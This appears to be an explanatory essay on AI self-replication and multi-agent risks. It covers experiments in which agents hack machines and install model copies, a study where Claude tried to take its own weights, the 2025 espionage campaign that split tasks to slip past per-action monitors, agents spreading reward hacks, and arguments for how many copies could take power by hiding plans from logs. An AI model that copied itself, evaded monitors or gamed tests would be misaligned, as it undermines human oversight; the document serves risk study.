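The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead of copies of themselves, because the models could not reach their own weights, which sit on their developers' servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can set up another company's model on a machine it has broken into. To replicate itself, it would also have to steal its own weights from Anthropic.

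| Model | Weights it installed | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

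GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B refused more than half the time, often because they identified the task as unauthorised access. Air and colleagues think these refusals offer little protection, because they were inconsistent, rewording the task as a competition or a safety test could get around them, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

### Four machines in one afternoon

Palisade tested whether a model's copies could go on to copy themselves. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put a different weakness on each of the last three, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine, with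 no human involvement. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

The prompt was identical each time and contained no information about the weaknesses, so each copy had to work out how to break in. But the researchers had configured every machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target, so the copies did not have to search for one.

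The chain shows that repeated copying is possible but not how often it works. For that, Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B many times at each stage in a simulated network, starting each later stage from a copy that had succeeded at the one before. The model produced a working copy in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If the stages are independent, a single attempt at all three, with no retries, would succeed with probability

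0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand tries. Counting refusals as failures lowers this to about one in 11,000, mainly because the model refused 78% of the time at the third stage.

The falling rates again came mostly from failures in handing over the task, transferring the weights and getting the model to run, not from worse hacking. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the second and third targets in about 95% of runs, compared with 64% for the original against the first. The weights are copied exactly, but each agent improvises the software around them, and a makeshift installation can make the next one harder.

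### When copies outnumber failures

The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that each copy gets one try. A copy that fails on one machine could try another, and the population can grow even if most attempts fail. Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For copies of a model, it is

successors per copy = attempts per copy × chance of success per attempt

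If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, a copy that makes five attempts produces an average of 0.95 successors, so the population tends to shrink. With six attempts, the average rises to 1.14 and the population doubles about every five generations. At the 9% success rate from the second target, a copy would need 12 attempts to replace itself, and at 6% it would need 17.

Even when the number of copies grows on average, a population has a good chance of dying out early. A copy that makes six independent attempts fails at all of them 28% of the time (0.81⁶ ≈ 0.28). If every copy makes six attempts, about 72% of populations that start from a single copy eventually die out. If ten copies start separate populations, the chance that all ten die out is about 4%.

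Defenders can lower the reproduction number by removing copies before they make many attempts. If each attempt takes about an hour and 19% succeed, defenders would have to remove the average copy within roughly five hours to keep the number below one. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days a copy could make 240 attempts and produce about 46 new copies, but only if it could find 240 machines as poorly protected as Palisade's, each with hardware that can run the model. A shortage of such machines would probably limit the spread long before the ten days were over.

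### What other tests measured

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told models to copy themselves before Palisade did. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they tested 32 models at Fudan University in Shanghai. They gave each agent the credentials for a second machine, so it did not have to break in, and told it to replicate itself there. Eleven of the models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven.

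That was a higher rate than Qwen3.5-122B achieved a year later at Palisade, even counting only the 30 runs in which it had already gained full control. It copied itself in nine of them. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of combining the break-in with the copying, though the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the Fudan agents had a tidy folder containing the model and scripts for starting it.

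Pan and colleagues emphasise the agents' planning and creativity. A successful plan had about 30 parts on average, many of which the agent added as it ran into obstacles. When the target's disk was too small, one agent deleted existing files. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, criticises the Fudan work for statistical gaps and describes the process as little more than using a command line to copy files, run them and check for errors. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, because every action was routine but the models could combine enough of them to produce a working copy.

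RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AISI, separately tests the abilities that replication needs: obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing them and staying in place. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. That standard is generous, because a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to meet it if attempts are independent. Since RepliBench scores each ability on its own, it also can't detect failures in moving from one stage to the next, which is where most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed.

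The most recent study is Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, from 12 October 2026. It asked whether a model could spread across cheap household devices, which are often badly secured. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes two main results:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, could set up the software to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.
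- GLM-5.2, a very large open model, spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

Neither result shows a model copying itself from one household device to another. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. The Straits Times reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that the small models that might fit on such devices could complete individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. Anthropic projected that, if small models kept improving at their past rate, one with around 30 billion parameters could manage the sequence by the end of 2026.

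| Study | Did the agent have to break in? | What did it install? | Did the copies make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan (2025) | No | Its own weights and harness | Not tested |
| RepliBench (2025) | Separate tests of each ability | Depended on the test | Not tested |
| Palisade (May 2026), Qwen models | Yes, through a planted weakness | Its own weights and harness | Yes |
| Palisade (May 2026), Claude and GPT | Yes, through a planted weakness | Qwen's weights and a harness | Not tested |
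| Anthropic (October 2026) | No, the devices were left open | A much smaller model | No, GLM-5.2 directed the spread |

### Would a model try this unprompted?

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked for the behaviour. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success on the institute's replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. It also said the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

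Some experiments have come closer by giving a model a reason to copy itself without asking it to. In one Fudan trial, the researchers told an agent to keep its system running and preserve its ongoing work during an upgrade, and gave it a file saying that the old version would be permanently shut down. The agent, which was the old version, installed a copy of itself on another server. It may have been following its instructions literally. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

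An agent that doesn't value its own survival might still copy itself as a sensible precaution if it has a long task and expects to be interrupted. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software to get a flag, and another agent could copy itself for an equally narrow reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their policies on this ability even as the models improved. Anthropic initially treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from its tracked capabilities to a category for further research, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

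### Outside the laboratory

Air and colleagues concede that their targets were much easier than most real ones. A real company might limit repeated requests, filter suspicious traffic and monitor for intruders. Real web applications also rarely store the login details for the machine they run on, so an attacker would usually need several more steps to take control of that machine. If a real target required three more steps, and the agent had a 50% chance of completing each one, the success rate would fall from 19% to about 2%, and a copy would need more than 40 attempts on average to make one new copy.

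The files are also hard to hide because they are so large. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 26 hours to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. In a data centre the transfer could take minutes and might not stand out, because companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen from a public website without being told to, instead of copying it from the first machine. Because the method varies, it is harder to write a rule that catches every case, but a company's administrators could still notice a sudden heavy load on its graphics processors.

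Few machines on the open internet have processors like these. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two high-end data-centre chips and Qwen3.6-27B on one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside test environments is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they have not tested this. An agent could rent machines instead of hacking them, but it would have to earn money and get past a provider's identity checks.

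The household devices Anthropic studied are plentiful but extremely slow. Fifteen Android TV boxes together ran Gemma4-26B at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 13 minutes for a 300-token paragraph. Anthropic estimated that, at such speeds, Gemma would need between 71 and 150 hours to set itself up on a new host. It also considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. Such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours per device, the fastest estimate for the smaller Qwen model.

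That last figure overstates the difficulty, because the copies would share the work. If every infected device could run an agent that infected one more every 28 hours, and no device was lost, 21 doublings would produce two million devices in under four weeks. But a single box can't run Gemma. If each copy had to set up 15 boxes to make another copy, at 71 hours per box, a doubling would take about 44 days, and reaching 133,000 copies would take about two years. Meanwhile, the devices would send each other large amounts of data, which an internet provider could easily see.

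Computer worms have done much of this for decades without any AI. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, and a modern worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes because its program is tiny. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's result "more a worm with a planner attached". The description is fair, but the planner makes a difference. An ordinary worm such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017, relies on weaknesses that its creators chose in advance, so defenders can stop it by fixing them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that used an open language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. It spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices, running its model on the machines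 it had taken over.

A worm of that kind would not need a full copy of the model on every machine. Ordinary code could handle familiar machines quickly and call a model only when something unexpected came up, which would avoid many of the delays in Anthropic's estimates. GovAI, a research organisation, surveyed experts for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, and they thought the danger was considerable. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts had little direct evidence to go on.

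### Copying a character instead of a model

An agent could avoid copying large files by leaving its weights behind. OpenClaw is an open-source harness for long-running personal agents, and a few text files describing an agent's character, aims and memories distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* puts the size of these files at around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. An agent could send them to a rented server in a fraction of a second, install OpenClaw there and start a second agent with the same personality. Both agents would use a commercial model over the internet.

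The post argues that this kind of replication is likely to appear sooner than the copying of weights because it takes much less skill. It also expects natural selection to play a part, since agents can edit their own files and the versions that spread best will become the most common, whether or not anyone intended that. But it considers the danger closer to that of computer viruses than to a threat to civilisation, because the harm would mostly be scams, spam and wasted computing power.

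These agents also depend on more people than a copied model does. The company that rents out the server can shut it down, the company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests, and banks can cut off its money. A single AI company could stop every copy that used its model, if it could recognise them. An agent might switch to another company's model, or to an open model on hardware it controlled. To run an open model, it would need a suitable machine, as Palisade's agents did.

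It's also unclear how much of an agent its text files preserve, since a different model might behave quite differently when given the same files. *Persona self-replication experiment* argues that prompts alone often fail to carry a persona from one model to another, and tests whether additional training can do it. The researchers took a persona from Reddit that describes itself as "awakened" and trained a version of GPT-4o to adopt it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed the persona about which traits a successor should have, and the two models wrote 50 conversations showing those traits. A fresh copy of GPT-4o rated the awakened identity well below six alternatives before training on the conversations, and well above them afterward, even without the persona prompt.

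In a second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers, one its own and one from the new copy with the same prompt, and had to pick its own. It was right in 58% of 50 tries, which is consistent with guessing. When the other answer came from an untrained GPT-4o given only the prompt, the persona was right just 22% of the time. It could evidently tell the two apart but usually mistook the untrained model's answer for its own. By this measure the prompt alone produced a convincing copy, so the test provides little evidence about what the training added. The persona also had a lot of help, since the researchers built the procedure and Claude turned the persona's wishes into training data.

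Even a perfect copy of a persona transfers only aims and habits. Its abilities come from whichever model runs it, so an agent that moved from a leading model to a weaker one might keep its plan for gaining power but lose the skill to carry it out.

### What the copy adds

A skilled human team could have installed Qwen on all four of Palisade's machines in an afternoon. Humans already had a name for each step, and hackers have long broken into machines to run their own software on them. The difference with AI is that the installed software could then do what the team had done. People who take over a computer still have to decide what to do with it, whereas Palisade's agent left behind a copy that could look for the next weakness by itself. Across the four machines, the agent and its copies spread without supervision, as an ordinary worm can, and adapted to unfamiliar machines, as a human hacker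 can, though only against easy targets.

Copying also makes an agent harder to shut down after someone discovers it. If the agent runs on one server, its operator can stop it by switching the server off. Once it has copied its weights elsewhere, the copies no longer depend on the original or on the company that made the model, so someone has to find and disable each one. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of removing any given copy, independently of the others. They would remove all of 100 copies 37% of the time, but all of 1,000 copies less than once in 20,000 tries. A single surviving copy could start spreading again if it still had machines to attack.

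In practice the chances would not be independent, which could help either side. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a trick that exposes one may expose them all, but they would also share any method of hiding that worked.

Persistence and growth can make an agent's early mistakes less damaging. A single agent that gets caught will probably face more suspicion next time, whereas a population of copies can lose many members this way and carry on. But more copies don't necessarily bring much more power. Anthropic's two million hijacked devices would provide less computing than a small company can rent, and a thousand agents that can't persuade a bank to release money may be no closer to getting it than one agent.

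## Many agents at once in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

An AI can work in many places at once without copying itself onto other people's machines, because any customer can start many instances of a commercial model on its developer's servers. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group doing this with Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was backed by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. Some news reports wrongly gave 30 as the number of break-ins.

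### How people and Claude divided the work

The operators chose the targets. They had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences.

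Spies have long told each helper only what that helper needs to know, and in this campaign the practice worked on an AI model. It would also get past a monitor that judges one action at a time.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing an attack for it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting its contents by their value as intelligence, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

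At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, several per second. Claude kept separate notes on each target, so it could work on several at once and resume after a break. The group used tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own software mostly connected these tools to Claude.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

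### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the addresses of the computers it came from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually publish these so that other victims can recognise that the same group attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that without them the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

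Both comments appear in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, along with an interview with Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein said Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with partner organisations. He also said the hardest part of the operation was building the program around Claude, and that people had done it. The 80 to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it presumably excludes this labour. It also depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs, which are good evidence of what Claude did but don't record everything people did elsewhere.

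Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, went further in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refusing to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. His doubt is less convincing now because criminals and government testers have since got models to do similar work.

### Cheaper, or different in kind?

The overall plan was to scan a network, break in, steal passwords, use them to reach other machines and copy the data, which is how textbooks describe an intrusion. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. That fits Anthropic's estimate that the human operators did only 10 to 20% of the work, since people doing that share can get through five to ten times as much, as long as the model keeps up. The campaign was therefore new in scale, but a large enough human team could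 have had the same results.

Attacking more targets still raises the chance of getting into at least one, even if no single attack improves. Suppose the handful of break-ins was five, or one in six targets. At that rate, a group with enough people to attack only three organisations would have had a 42% chance of getting into at least one. A tenfold saving in labour would let the same group attack 30, raising the chance above 99%.

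Speed can also let an AI succeed with a documented plan that would fail for people. A company that takes a day to act on an alarm may stop human intruders who need three days to reach the valuable data, but not an agent that needs four hours. None of the break-ins that Anthropic described clearly depended on speed in this way, so the 2025 campaign looks mostly like a cheaper version of something states already did.

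A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reached a similar judgment about a much larger number of attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a sharp increase in these attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using agent programs originally meant for security testing, especially one named Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These programs worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

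A weakness could no longer go unnoticed for as long. The agency's example was a forgotten access key, which might once have gone undiscovered for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. A company that leaves such a key exposed is in effect relying on nobody having the patience to look for it. It loses that protection when searching takes little effort, even though the attacker does nothing new.

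The NCSC expected this pattern to continue. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicted that AI would increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The review also considered AI more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. But a week before the review came out, AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on.

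The judgment of November 2026 describes what attackers had been doing, but AI can do more than that. On 1 December AISI, the institute that had tested Mythos 5, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of them.

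AISI gave the Astra models a goal and no other guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, built their own tools and devised new techniques. Some of these techniques may arrange known methods in new ways, and others may be new steps, but either kind would go beyond the attacks the NCSC had described a week earlier.

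The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them more access than intended, and no person or AI was watching the network for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the NCSC that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

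### What ten thousand attempts can do

Unlikely plans are worth trying when each attempt takes little effort. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each succeeds with probability *p*. AlphaGo's model of human players assigned move 37 a probability of 0.0001. At that probability, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 46,000 have a 99% chance. For any small *p*, an attacker needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance and 4.6 times as many for 99%.

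The successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, ten thousand attempts would cost about $1.7 million. Ten thousand instances working at once would finish them within a day, while a single instance would need more than 17 years. People could divide the work in the same way, but no human organisation could put ten thousand equally skilled hackers to work on one network overnight.

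These figures depend on three conditions. The attempts must be independent, someone must recognise the success, and the failures must not alert a defender.

Attempts by copies of one model are not very independent, because the copies share blind spots. For example, a model might never solve 99 out of 100 problems of some kind, however often it tries, and solve the remaining one in 1% of its attempts. Averaged over all the problems, an attempt would still succeed one time in ten thousand. But ten thousand attempts at a randomly chosen problem would have only about a 1% chance of producing a solution, because no copy can solve the other 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may have been of this kind, in which case another thousand copies would not have helped.

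An attacker can reduce the overlap by giving the copies different instructions or by using several models. Shared habits can also help the attacker when the targets are alike. If many companies use the same faulty software, an attack that works for one copy against one company will probably work for the other copies against the rest.

It is easy to tell whether a password opens an account, but success is harder to recognise when the agent itself reports the result and, like Claude in 2025, sometimes reports things that aren't true. Ten thousand attempts at *p* = 0.0001 produce one real success on average. If agents wrongly claimed success in 1% of their failed attempts, they would also make about a hundred false claims. At ten minutes per claim, a person would need about 17 hours to check them all. For some goals, such as winning an official's trust, it may take months to tell which attempts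 worked.

The alarm condition is the hardest to meet, because every failure gives the defender a chance to notice. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that shuts out all the copies, an alarm is ten times as likely as a success on each try. The chance that success comes first is therefore at most one in 11, or about 9%, however many attempts are made. Starting all the attempts at once avoids this limit only if they finish before the defender reacts, and ten thousand simultaneous attempts are hard to miss. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 campaign because of its persistence, and the NCSC found that the agent programs of 2026 were easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might be stealthier.

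Defenders can make this harder still. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make, which lowers *k*, and removing details from error messages that could help an agent plan its next move. It also recommends planting tripwires, such as fake login details where no legitimate user would look. These give early warning and waste some of the agent's attempts.

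### Passing on what one copy finds

Copies of an AI can build on one another's discoveries instead of each starting from nothing. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept structured files of the services, passwords and data it found. Other operators could use these files to take over the work, and Anthropic saw signs that the group behind the campaign handed its access to further teams for longer operations. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents left behind accounts that later agents used.

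Sharing progress helps agents most when a plan has several steps. Suppose a plan has three steps, and an agent gets each one right once in a hundred tries. An agent that must get all three right in a single run succeeds once in a million runs. If the agents share their progress, one of them finds the first step after about a hundred tries, the others start from there, and the whole plan takes about 300 tries on average. This works only while the results of earlier steps remain usable. If a defender changes a stolen password, for example, all the agents have to start over.

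Agents can also pass on behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly instances of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to stop and report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

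Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece accepted or rejected.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (nearly always rejecting it) | 34% |

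In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the code, so the agents had picked up the idea rather than simply copying. Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. Agents could see from the record that the method worked, and they could infer from the label that the system would tolerate it. When the researcher added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission mattered but was not the only cause.

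To see how far a cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, these kept the final share down to 12%.

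These results and the formula for repeated attempts imply that a team can behave much worse than its members do alone. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%. Once the record shows that the cheat was accepted, nearly all the others may cheat too. Testing one agent at a time would show only that the model usually obeys the rule.

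The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation did cheat more on a new problem, 70% of the time compared with 32% otherwise, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The experiments involved only one kind of cheat, which each agent could have found by itself, so they show how a team can make a rare tactic common but not whether a team invents tactics that none of its members would invent alone.

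### When one agent does better

Adding agents can also make a system worse at its task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on four sets of tasks, with a similar computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than one agent. The teams used much of their budget on messages between agents, and no single agent kept track of the whole plan.

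Agents that worked separately and never checked one another also multiplied errors about 17 times by the researchers' measure, compared with about four times for teams with a coordinator. Teams helped less, and sometimes did harm, once a single agent could already solve roughly 45% of the tasks. The models dated from 2025. Newer ones may coordinate better, but they can also solve more alone, which leaves a team less to add.

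The 2025 espionage campaign suited a team of agents because its 30 targets were mostly unrelated. An instance of Claude that failed against a bank didn't delay the one attacking a chemical manufacturer. Inside a single organisation, the work was more like the planning task, since each stolen password determined which machines Claude could try next. More instances would let an attacker try more organisations, but would do less to speed up a long plan against any one organisation.

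## Two arguments that many copies could take power

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used many instances of Claude to break into a handful of organisations. According to two well-known arguments, far larger numbers of AI systems could take over a country, or even the world, by mostly familiar means. In one, the systems act together on their own behalf, and in the other, a few people use them to seize power.

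### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems acting for themselves could defeat humanity. Earlier authors, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligent system that planned better than people and invented weapons they could not match. Karnofsky thought AI would not need such an advantage. He assumed only that each system could do what a skilled remote worker can, and that the systems all cooperated to overthrow humanity, for reasons he left to later posts.

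He compares the systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation using only the internet. Even without bodies on Earth, they could make money, break into computers and pay or threaten people to act for them. AI systems could do the same, and could also spend money on renting hardware to run more copies. Some could research how to run more copies on each machine, which would make their numbers grow faster.

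However, people own the machines and can switch them off. In Karnofsky's account, the copies therefore behave well while their numbers grow, much as revolutionaries avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a real opportunity. Meanwhile they look for servers and property that nobody will shut down. They might:

- recruit people to rent servers for them, through deceit, blackmail or honest offers of good treatment later;
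- take control of a company's own servers while appearing to work for the company;
- defend a piece of territory with weapons that AI already operates, or make a deal with a government.

From there, the copies would earn more money, infiltrate other computers and build or take over enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.

People have already named blackmail, front companies and hacking as strategies, so the argument depends mainly on new scale and on the AI's ability to copy itself. But it describes some steps only in very broad terms. "Develop advanced weapons" is a familiar phrase, yet developing them might take years and require methods that nobody has thought of. We can't tell from the number of copies how hard such a step would be for them.

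### How many copies?

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparing it with the human brain. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. He put this at more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

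Language models allow a simple check. Suppose a model has *N* parameters, the numbers that make up its network, and trains on *D* tokens. To generate one token, it multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a total, which takes about 2*N* operations. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Training therefore takes 6*ND* operations, enough to generate

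6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The model's size cancels out. If *D* is 15 trillion, the same computation generates 45 trillion tokens. A copy that produces ten tokens per second, roughly the speed of a very fast reader, would need 4.5 trillion seconds, or about 143,000 years, to write them all.

The training computation could thus run 143,000 copies for a year, about as many people as one large technology company employs. Karnofsky's figure is about 2,200 times higher, entirely because of the amount of training data. At ten tokens per second, a copy that uses 10¹⁴ operations per second has about 5 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, 2,200 times as many as 15 trillion. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations came from a forecast of what human-level AI would require, whereas 15 trillion tokens is typical of the text used to train large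 language models in the mid-2020s. Reinforcement learning adds to the training computation. If it doubled the total, the smaller estimate would double to about 286,000 copies.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts instead from all the hardware a company owns, which can be far more than it needs to train one model. They suppose that by 2030 an AI company could afford hardware that performs 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the hardware could run between a million and 10 billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an average American worker.

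| Starting point | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation (Karnofsky) | 10³⁰ operations to train, 10¹⁴ per second for each copy | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Training computation (language model) | 15 trillion tokens to train, ten tokens per second for each copy | About 143,000 copies for a year |
| A company's hardware in 2030 (Davidson and colleagues) | 10²³ operations per second in total, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for each copy | 1 million to 10 billion copies at once |

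The low and high results can both be right. At full efficiency, hardware with 10²³ operations per second could train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 15 minutes, or run 5 billion copies of that model at ten tokens per second. Five billion copies working for 15 minutes do as much work as 143,000 copies in a year. The number of copies that can run at once therefore depends on how much hardware exists and who controls it, and the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to either.

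### Somewhere to run them

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AI systems could hide in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. This would be difficult by his own figures. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, enough to run ten copies by his estimate, and uses about 700 watts. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million of these chips and 21 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but not enough to run that many copies in a small underground space.

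A hidden headquarters is more plausible for a smaller group. Ten thousand copies would need about a thousand H100s, and an ordinary commercial building could supply the 0.7 megawatts to run them. Hundreds of millions would have to run in large data centres, whose owners would believe the copies were working for them. If 300 million copies secretly spent 1% of their time on their own plans, they would do as much hidden work as 3 million working full-time. The owners might not notice losing 1% of the output, but they would have logs of what the copies wrote, so the copies would have to keep their plans out of the logs or tamper with the logs.

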